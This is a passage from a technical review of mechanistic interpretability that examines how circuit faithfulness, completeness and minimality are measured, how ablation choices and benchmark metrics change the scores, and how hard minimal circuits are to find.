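A researcher who starts with {A, +1} can make it "complete" by deleting +1, which is odd for a criterion meant to detect missing parts. The three-node circuit counts as minimal because removing either extra node alone ruins the output, even though removing both together would not harm the output.

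Minimality also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If −1 and +1 form a single node, that node always outputs 0, so removing it never matters and the full circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the circuit minimal again, although the computation is the same. Niels and Iván say that finer division can also make a minimal circuit non-minimal, if one adds a node that sums −1 and +1 before passing the result on. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, however, the summing node counts as relevant, because removing it once −1 is gone raises the score from 0 to 1.

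The example with the canceling nodes assumes that ablation sets activations to zero. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages instead. Because the two extra nodes are constant, this would leave them unchanged, and they would correctly appear irrelevant. The problem returns if two components vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel, because an average then fails to reproduce either one. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small oppose each other in a similar way, though they do not cancel exactly. The objection about overlap applies to any ablation method.

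### Settling for necessity and sufficiency

Chang and Bergen give "completeness" another meaning, although they attribute it to Wang and colleagues. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behavior in at least one ablated version of the model, and a circuit complete if it contains every relevant parameter. In the example with canceling nodes, {A} is incomplete by this definition, because +1 affects the behavior once −1 is ablated. {A} is complete under Wang and colleagues' formula, which only involves removing components from inside the circuit and so never removes one canceling node without the other.

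A circuit that is complete in Chang and Bergen's sense is both sufficient and necessary. Everything outside it is irrelevant in every ablated version of the model, so a researcher can remove all of it without affecting the behavior. If the researcher removes the circuit instead, nothing that remains can affect the behavior. Proving completeness means testing every ablated version, which is rarely feasible, so Chang and Bergen suggest using the weaker criteria of sufficiency and necessity directly.

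Ideally, if a model does f₀ and a circuit contributes f₁, the model without the circuit should do f₀ − f₁. In the sufficiency test, the circuit is added to a minimal subnetwork that does some simpler behavior g, and the combination should do g + f₁. This applies only where it makes sense to add and subtract behaviors. The circuit must also be minimal, because a full model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

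This replaces millions of tests with two, but the two can miss parts that contribute to the behavior. In the toy network, {A, B1} produces the behavior and the network loses the behavior without it, so it passes both tests even though it omits B2. Passing both can support a claim that the circuit is able to produce the behavior and the rest of the model is not. A claim that the circuit includes every part that could contribute needs more evidence.

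Chang and Bergen's own example is the bigram subnetwork, a set of weights that predicts each next token from the current token alone. In Pythia-1B they found one that used 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back). Its surprisal, a measure of how unlikely each token is under its predictions, correlated at 0.959 with the surprisal of true bigram predictions. Ablating it harmed the model about as much as ablating a subnetwork trained to preserve the model's overall predictions, while ablating a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. The subnetwork is therefore sufficient for bigram prediction and necessary for next-token prediction in general, whereas the definitions require both tests to concern the same behavior. Chang and Bergen also say that the subnetwork may not be complete, since other weights might produce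 the same predictions.

The ablation result is important because a search can find a high-scoring subnetwork even among random weights. In a version of Pythia-1B with trained embeddings but random weights everywhere else, a search with no pressure to keep the subnetwork small found one with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the fully trained model. The random layers had learned nothing, so the search itself must have assembled the behavior from the hundreds of millions of weights available. A sufficiency score obtained by such a search is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

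### Scores above 1

Normalized faithfulness has no upper limit. Suppose some components add 5 to a model's logit difference and others subtract 3, so that the full model scores 2. A circuit that contains only the helpful components scores 5, so its faithfulness is 5/2 = 2.5.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a faithfulness score of 3.48 for a circuit of 65 sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. They studied openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" could be what the politician signed or the subject of the next clause. A comma fits the first reading and "was" fits the second. The score means that the circuit's preference between these continuations, measured relative to the fully ablated baseline, was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's.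 Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacked many important features that push the other way. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly toward 1, and sometimes away from it.

For another type of sentence ("The guitarist knew the song"), a circuit of 155 features scored 0.20. The corresponding circuits in the larger Gemma-2-2b scored 0.23 and 0.07. A score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Marks and colleagues had the same difficulty. The circuit they annotated in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Hanna and Mueller accept that they cannot claim to have found the full mechanism, but argue that the most influential features are still enough to answer their questions about syntax.

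Omitting components can raise or lower the score, so a score near 1 does not show that a circuit contains the right ones. The circuit may be missing both helpful and harmful components whose effects on the score cancel out.

The way researchers average can also inflate the score. Marks and colleagues average performance over all prompts and then divide the circuit's average by the full model's, while Hanna and Mueller compute the ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose the full model is 4 above the ablated baseline on one prompt and 0.1 above it on another, and the circuit is 2 and 0.3 above. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75, but dividing the averages gives 1.15/2.05 = 0.56. When ratios are averaged, a prompt on which the full model has almost no preference can dominate the result.

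### Scoring circuits of every size

A faithfulness score describes a circuit of one size, but most search methods rank all components and leave the cutoff to the researcher. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public test suite with a leaderboard, scores the whole ranking. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe how a competition used it. The evaluator builds circuits from the top 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the model, patches the rest with activations from an altered prompt, and computes the normalized faithfulness f at each size. If k is the fraction of the model that the circuit includes, two areas summarize the curve:

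CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

Higher values of the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) are better, and the best value of the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behavior.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the entry with the highest CPR averaged the rankings of four methods. Its CPR was 2.43 and its CMD was 0.03, compared with a CMD of 0.75 for a random ranking. A CPR of 2.43 means that f lies on average 1.43 above the ideal, so the CMD of the same circuits must be at least 1.43. The CMD of 0.03 must therefore come from a second family of circuits. Presumably the method chose one family to raise performance and the other to match the model.

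Scores have since grown much larger. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method leads MIB's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns an importance score for each component by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a circuit size at random, patches the components that currently rank too low to fit, and adjusts the importance scores to raise the remaining circuit's logit difference. It therefore trains on almost exactly what CPR measures. At an average of 5.6, the circuits' logit difference in favor of the right answer is typically several times the intact model's.

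Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide scores below 1 at others. Large circuits also dominate the measure, because it is an area on a linear scale. Circuits containing 50 to 100 percent of the model take up half the scale, while those of up to 1 percent, which a person might hope to understand, take up less than a hundredth. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because f climbs from 0 to 1 over that upper half. Several baseline entries in Arad and colleagues' results have a CPR of 0.26, barely better than chance.

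To address this, Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness. For each circuit size, they calculate how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, then average these rates over the logarithm of the size. Small circuits therefore count substantially toward the score, which cannot exceed 1. Their method has a much smaller advantage on this measure. Depending on the type of component, it ranks first or slightly behind integrated gradients, an older technique that estimates each component's effect from gradients.

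Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a similar average, the circuit recognition score, which counts any faithfulness above 1 as exactly 1. They compare two rankings for verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B and show that the choice of summary can reverse which ranking scores better. Circuits built from one ranking recover the behavior from the smallest sizes onward, while circuits built from the other recover nothing until they include about 1 percent of the candidates, after which their faithfulness rises above 1.

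| Summary | Early ranking | Late ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

They also rescored Arora and colleagues' published circuits on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. They summed 1 − CMD across the combinations, for a maximum of 12, and got 1.0 for those circuits and 9.1 for their own method. A random ranking should get about 3, at 0.25 per combination. Arora and colleagues' method, which leads by CPR, therefore does worse than chance by CMD, mostly because of overshoot. Its circuits are still useful, since their faithfulness rises earlier than that of the rival method's circuits and they earn a higher circuit recognition score. They produce the behavior at small sizes but too much of it at larger ones, which is a serious fault if the aim is to explain how strongly the intact model prefers an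 answer.

### What a faithfulness ranking leaves out

All of these summaries measure sufficiency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a necessity score that they call kill:

kill = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

This score is 1 minus Marks and colleagues' removal score, so its ideal value is 1 instead of 0. In a separate comparison across fifteen model-task combinations, Arora and colleagues' method had the higher faithfulness in eight, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method had the higher kill score in twelve. Each method did better on the score closest to its training objective. Arora and colleagues train by patching everything outside the circuit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the circuit itself.

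A high kill score could also come from breaking something that the model needs for many tasks. To check for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues remove the same circuit while the model performs other tasks, and subtract the average damage:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

The limits ensure that a circuit gets no credit for doing more damage than patching every candidate would, or for improving another task. On Qwen3-1.7B, a ranking based on integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three, where removing the supposed circuit harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the one it was meant to explain. Its top heads for different tasks also overlapped more than twice as much as when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by patching each one directly.

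## How much does the score depend on the experimenter's choices?

Experimenters measure a faithfulness score with most of the network's normal computation replaced. To score their indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues kept 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and overwrote the other 118. The score depends on the replacement values experimenters choose, the connections they leave intact, and the prompts they use.

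### What each replacement value erases

Suppose a component helps a network choose between "is" and "are". It outputs 6 after a singular subject and 4 after a plural one. The constant 5 signals that a verb comes next, and the remaining +1 or −1 gives the subject's number. If half the test sentences are singular, the three usual replacements do the following:

| Replacement | Value | Erases | Preserves |
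| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | the number and the verb signal | nothing |
| Mean over the test sentences | 5 | the number | the verb signal |
| Resampled from another sentence | 4 or 6 | this sentence's number | the verb signal, along with the other sentence's number |

Miller and colleagues prefer mean and resampled values because these delete only what varies across a set of prompts, while zeros can push the network far from its usual activations. But the mean has a similar problem here, since no sentence produces a 5. A resampled value occurs in normal use, but it can point to a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues saw this when Pythia-2.8B had to name which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean values in the whole network, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With resampled values it was never right, because the values always came from a prompt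 about a player of a different sport.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the input, which is the purpose of ablation, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false information may make the network treat the input as a different one. It may also contradict the intact components' outputs, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training, to which they may respond arbitrarily. A keep-only test makes such contradictions likely, because a few components process the actual sentence while the rest hold values from another sentence or from no sentence at all.

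Circuits found with one kind of replacement value can fail under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing the description of a Python function, all found with resampled values. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still had an accuracy of 0.92. The paper's results suggest that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement value as the experimenter ablates more connections.

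Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits in five Pythia models for a copying task, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". With resampled values, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.96. With mean values, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.68, and with zeros, the circuits in the larger models did little better than chance.

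Such disagreements do not always mean that one test is wrong. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every string. Resampling preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zeros remove it, so the circuit must include the connection. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods, which all use or approximate resampling, against the circuit required under zeros, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues tested the methods against the circuit required under resampling, and had them all work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

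### Retesting published circuits

Wang and colleagues' score of 87 percent came from replacing whole heads with mean values, while keeping each circuit head active only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and measured how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit recovered:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. With token positions specified, the median was well over 100 percent.
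- Resampled values gave lower scores than mean values, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ignoring the distinction between token positions consistently lowered the score.
- Computing the mean from more sentences steadily raised it.
- Sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") scored higher than those that name the recipient first.

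The median above 100 percent is a particular problem because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections and token positions, and this version tests that claim most directly. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

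Keeping fewer connections can raise the score, probably because some of the connections leaving a circuit's heads push the model away from the right answer. Makou and colleagues found the opposite effect on their copying task. They tested a core of connections that appeared in the circuits for every set of inputs. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model, when they kept only those connections, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every connection leaving the same components. The gap grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. Since keeping fewer connections can raise or lower the score, a score for whole components can't be converted into a score for connections. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail its discoverers used to describe it.

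They also retested the Python circuit that earlier researchers had found in a small four-layer model. When they ablated individual connections, replacing activations with mean values gave a much better score than replacing them with resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions gave low scores, which suggests that important computation also happens at positions the earlier researchers had left out.

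### Choosing the least harmful value

Li and Janson propose to remove the arbitrariness by using whichever constant does the least damage. They call this optimal ablation. If M(x) is the model's normal prediction, and M(x; a) is its prediction when a component always outputs a, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the inputs x,

where L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Gradient descent finds an approximate value.

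No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than a*. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might be, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Zero, the mean and a value from an independently drawn prompt are all chosen independently of the input. Because a* reveals no more about the input than these replacements do, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from these replacements to spoofing.

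On the indirect object task, that extra damage was most of the total. For the median attention head or feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zeros. The choice of method also affected how good Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit looked. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size found by search had an error only 29 percent lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with errors 84 to 85 percent lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method because, they argue, careful manual work had probably identified the important components.

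A fitted constant can carry only information that the inputs have in common. If every prompt in a test had the same right answer, fitted constants might produce that answer without a circuit. Li and Janson also fit the constants and select the circuit at the same time, so some of the performance may come from the fitting, as with Chang and Bergen's search through random weights. A suitable control would be an empty circuit with constants fitted in the same way.

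### Inputs between the samples

All of these tests use a finite list of inputs. Hadad and colleagues asked whether a circuit that passes on such a list also passes on every input close to it. They used small image-recognition networks, whose inputs can vary continuously. They built circuits by removing one component at a time as long as the circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's.

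One version of the procedure checked on sample images whether the circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's output. The other used a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs stay within that tolerance for every image in a small region around the samples. Both versions set everything outside the circuit to zero. Hadad and colleagues built 100 circuits with each version for each set of images.

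| Images | Size, sampled | Faithful throughout the region | Size, verified | Faithful throughout the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% |

The 100 percent rate follows from the procedure, which never removes a component without a proof. It is more informative that this guarantee required only one to three extra components on average. The sampled circuits have low rates, but a single bad point anywhere in the region counts as a failure, so a circuit that fails may still agree with the network almost everywhere nearby.

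Hadad and colleagues ran a similar test on replacement values. They held the images fixed and let the rest of the network take any values it could reach on images in the region. Circuits found using zeros as replacement values stayed within the tolerance in 38.0 to 58.0 percent of cases, and those found using means did so in 33.3 to 63.3 percent. Verified circuits of similar size again reached 100 percent.

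The proofs are slow. In the first experiment, building a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while building the sampled version took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification methods cannot yet handle the largest models. For language models, researchers have to try other prompts instead.

### Prompts the circuit was not found on

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing only the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit on each variant and measured its faithfulness on related variants. A circuit failed to transfer to another variant if it was less faithful there than the circuit found on that variant, by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one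 transferred in 86, and neither transferred in 7.

A circuit can be much less faithful on questions that differ from those used to find it. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and their boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and must say what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

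Searching over more kinds of prompts does not solve the problem, because a single circuit can combine several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in Llama-3.1-8B, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of these two circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

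A circuit can also do better on new prompts than its supposed mechanism should allow. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect object circuit on sentences that repeat both names, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" just before the clause in which John gives someone a drink. The circuit supposedly works by discarding the repeated name, so it should have no basis for choosing when both names are repeated.

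| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model performed worse on the new sentences, but the circuit's performance hardly dropped. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. The circuit includes connections to its repetition-detecting heads only from the second mention of the giver, because no other name is repeated in the original sentences. The keep-only test replaces the connections from every other position with averages, so the heads can detect only that "John" is repeated, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, several of these heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

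When Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the recipient's repeated mentions, the ratios fell to 0.765 and 0.778. They added 10 connections for two mentions and 20 for three to the original 110, and no new heads. The original circuit contained the right heads, but the test had helped it reach the answer by cutting off the misleading inputs.

### What a high score should be compared with

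Even with fixed prompts and replacement values, a score needs a reference point. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of these set an ideal standard:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
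- Minimality: removing any one of the circuit's connections matters more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to two transformers compiled from programs and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
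| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Python descriptions | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | fail | fail | fail |

Passing Shi and colleagues' equivalence and independence tests means only that the tests found no significant evidence against the circuit. They did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault.

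An easier sufficiency test compares a circuit with 100 random ones, each built by adding random paths through the network until it reaches a chosen size. To pass, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90 percent of random circuits, at the 5 percent significance level. The indirect object and date circuits passed even against random circuits that contained 90 percent of the model. A random circuit of that size can easily lack a connection that the task needs, which makes this result less surprising.

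Beating random circuits is a minimum requirement. All 75 of Makou and colleagues' circuits beat 100 random circuits of the same size, even though many of the 75 stopped working when zeros replaced the resampled values. The comparison can also depend on the replacement value. Shi and colleagues found that removing the indirect object or date circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they used resampled values, but not when they used zeros.

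Circuits for other tasks are a stricter comparison than random sets of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks from five models. On most tasks, this harmed performance more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Comparing the circuits only with random sets would not have shown how much they have in common.

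A keep-only score should also be checked against a removal test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, compared its circuits with other sets of heads. Under zero ablation, one of these other sets had the highest keep-only score on several languages in a Llama model, but removing it did much less damage than removing the paper's circuit. The paper suggests that such a score can come from redundancy, or from silencing other heads that interfere with the task.

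### Is it enough to state the conditions?

Miller and colleagues take roughly the view that a score is still meaningful as long as the researcher states the baseline and the set of inputs. On the indirect object task, they recommend a baseline of zeros if the researcher wants the circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next, and a baseline of means if the researcher takes that as given. The two scores measure different things, as they do for the compiled program. *Circuit Condensation* limits its claims in this way, stating that its connection counts do not imply that a circuit works with everything else set to zero.

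Two correct measurements can differ because the experimenters made different choices, so comparing scores requires checking how each was measured. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same method, so those studies' scores can't be ranked against each other.

Even when a paper states its test conditions in full, an accurate score does not show that a circuit works the way the model does. Nainani and colleagues reported all their prompts and replacement values, and their ratio of 2.586 was accurate under those conditions, but it came from a shortcut that the test had created. The mixed circuit for addition and boxes also had accurate scores on a stated set of prompts, but those scores did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Finding these problems required checking what the heads attended to, or testing on prompts chosen to separate the possible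 explanations.

Some researchers accept a weaker test because stricter ones are hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, though it acknowledges that this can put a model into unnatural states and remove variation that the model relies on. Causal scrubbing, the stricter alternative it considers, replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the researcher's explanation is right. In early trials, even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

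A more practical check is to repeat the experiment with several replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did this for heads that let a model learn from examples in the prompt to do "off-by-one addition", in which every sum is one too high. Ablating the heads with zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt always made the model give the ordinary sum. Li and Subramani's main conclusions also held with zeros and with means. Both studies removed only a limited set of components. A keep-only test replaces nearly everything, so agreement across replacement values is harder to achieve and would be stronger evidence.

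## What is a minimal sufficient set, and can it be found?

The whole network always passes a sufficiency test, so passing means little unless the circuit is small. Researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient set, which produces the behavior and has no unnecessary parts. But "minimal" can be defined in several ways, and a circuit that satisfies a weak definition can be much larger than necessary.

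### Four strengths of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues start from any yes-or-no test of sufficiency, such as whether a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's. Given such a test, a sufficient circuit is:

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail;
- subset-minimal if removing any group of parts, of any size, makes it fail;
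- cardinally minimal if no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network has fewer parts.

Each condition is stricter than the one before it. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts. It combines the parts' outputs by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Part | Output |
| --- | --- |
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
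| v6 | always 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the whole network outputs x2. A circuit is sufficient if the XOR of its parts equals x2 for every input.

| Circuit | Strongest condition it meets | Why it fails the next one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all six parts | quasi-minimal | removing v6 changes nothing |
| v1, v2, v3 | locally minimal | removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is sufficient |
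| v2, v4 | subset-minimal | v1 alone is smaller |
| v1 | cardinally minimal | |

Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, and describe v1 as its one essential part. But the other four parts cancel in pairs, so removing any one of them leaves its partner uncancelled. The circuit is therefore locally minimal too, and quasi-minimality and local minimality differ here only because of v6.

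The network has 64 possible circuits, and 16 of them are sufficient. All 16 are quasi-minimal, 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and 1 is cardinally minimal. The number of circuits that "a minimal circuit" could refer to therefore ranges from 1 to 16, depending on which definition of minimality a researcher uses.

The toy network from earlier sections needs A and at least one of B1 and B2. The full set {A, B1, B2} is only quasi-minimal, because it is still sufficient without B1. {A, B1} and {A, B2} are both cardinally minimal. The full set counts as minimal under Wang and colleagues' minimality score, but it fails even local minimality.

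### Why pruning can get stuck

Most searches for small circuits use some form of greedy pruning. The researcher starts with the full network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves it out if the rest is still sufficient. One pass over n components takes n tests. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but can take up to n(n+1)/2 tests.

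Finding a quasi-minimal circuit among n components takes only about log₂ n tests. The researcher lists the components and removes the first half, then removes more of the list if the remaining circuit still works, or less if it doesn't. The search ends at one component whose removal makes the circuit stop working. With 46,080 components, this takes 16 tests, while finding a locally minimal circuit could take about a billion.

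Even a locally minimal circuit can contain a lot of waste. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has three hidden neurons, each of which outputs x. The network computes

v1 − v2 + v3 = x.

Removing v1 or v3 leaves 0, and removing v2 leaves 2x. Greedy pruning therefore keeps all three neurons, although v3 alone is enough. If the network has m canceling pairs, greedy pruning keeps 2m + 1 neurons when one is enough.

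Greedy pruning avoids this problem if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. A single pass then always reaches a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass returned a circuit C, but a smaller circuit D inside C was also sufficient. C must contain some component c that D lacks. When the pass tried removing c, the remaining circuit still contained all of D, so by monotonicity it was sufficient. The pass would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

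The test on the toy network is monotone, since switching on another part never lowers the score. The test on the XOR network is not monotone, because v1 is sufficient but v1 and v2 together are not. Ordinary tests on language models aren't guaranteed to be monotone either. Adding GPT-2 small's negative name movers to a circuit can lower its score, and a circuit that must match the full model's score can fail by exceeding it.

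Hadad and colleagues prove that one demanding test is monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass after components are added. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every input in a region, while its complement takes any values it could take on inputs in a region at least as large. A component added to the circuit takes its actual value instead of arbitrary ones, and the test already covered that value. But the proof assumes that some single input in the region produces any given mixture of activations from different inputs. Trained networks have no obvious reason to satisfy this, because their components respond to the same input and vary together.

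When a sufficiency test is not monotone, a search has to do more than remove components one at a time. *ApproxBrain* uses a test that is explicitly not monotone, and its search also removes small groups of neurons together and swaps kept neurons for discarded ones.

### Blocking sets and joint necessity

Monotonicity also connects sufficiency to removal. A set of components is a blocking set if no circuit that avoids it can produce the behavior. Checking this directly would mean testing every such circuit. With a monotone test, it is enough to remove the set from the full network and check whether the behavior is destroyed, because if any circuit among the remaining components were sufficient, all the remaining components together would be sufficient too.

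The toy network has two minimal sets of each kind:

| Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets |
| --- | --- |
| {A, B1} | {A} |
| {A, B2} | {B1, B2} |

Each column determines the other. A set "hits" a family of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. A alone hits both sufficient sets because it belongs to both, and B1 and B2 together hit both because each belongs to one. These are the two blocking sets. Hitting both blocking sets requires A and either B1 or B2, which gives back the two sufficient sets.

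The same holds for any monotone test. A sufficient circuit must hit every blocking set, because removing one it missed would leave the circuit intact. Conversely, a circuit that hits every blocking set must be sufficient. If it were not, its complement would be a blocking set that it does not hit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient circuit is the smallest set that hits every blocking set, and vice versa.

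The members of a blocking set are jointly necessary, because the network fails when all of them are removed together. A circuit is therefore sufficient exactly when it includes at least one member of every blocking set. Someone who knew every blocking set could work out every sufficient circuit without running a keep-only test. This doesn't contradict the earlier point that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, because that point was about a single part or circuit. Ablating components one at a time finds only the blocking sets of size one, so in the toy network it finds {A} and misses {B1, B2}.

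A circuit whose removal destroys the behavior must therefore overlap with every sufficient circuit. If two sufficient circuits share no parts, removing either one leaves the other in place.

None of this is guaranteed when the test is not monotone. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the output, so a researcher would count all five as individually necessary. But v1 is sufficient alone, and so is {v2, v4}, so no part belongs to every sufficient circuit. Each ablation changes the output because it leaves in place parts whose effects are no longer cancelled.

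Hadad and colleagues also use the duality to search for the smallest circuit. Their algorithm removes each component on its own, then each pair, and so on, and records which removals block the behavior. After each size, it computes the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set containing at least one component from every blocking set found so far. This set cannot be larger than the smallest sufficient circuit, so the search can stop if the set is sufficient. In the toy network, A is the only component whose removal alone blocks the behavior, so the smallest hitting set is {A}, which is not sufficient. Removing pairs then reveals the blocking set {B1, B2}. The smallest hitting set becomes {A, B1} or {A, B2}, and the search stops because either one is sufficient.

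They tried this on 50 images with a digit classifier of 31 neurons, using blocking sets of up to three. In some runs, the circuit found by greedy pruning was already as small as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit existed. Even at this scale, this method was the slowest of those they compared, and a model with 46,080 components has about 16 trillion sets of three.

### Which searches are intractable

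In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of feed-forward layers, and counted each neuron as a component. They asked which questions about these circuits an algorithm could answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

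| Question about the network's output on one input | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete |
| Is there a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete |
| What is one subset-minimal circuit, of any size? | open |
| What is one quasi-minimal circuit, and which part breaks it? | polynomial time |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete, so at least as hard as the NP-complete questions |
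| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Do some k neurons hit every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| Can the network lose any k neurons from a given set and keep its output? | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small |

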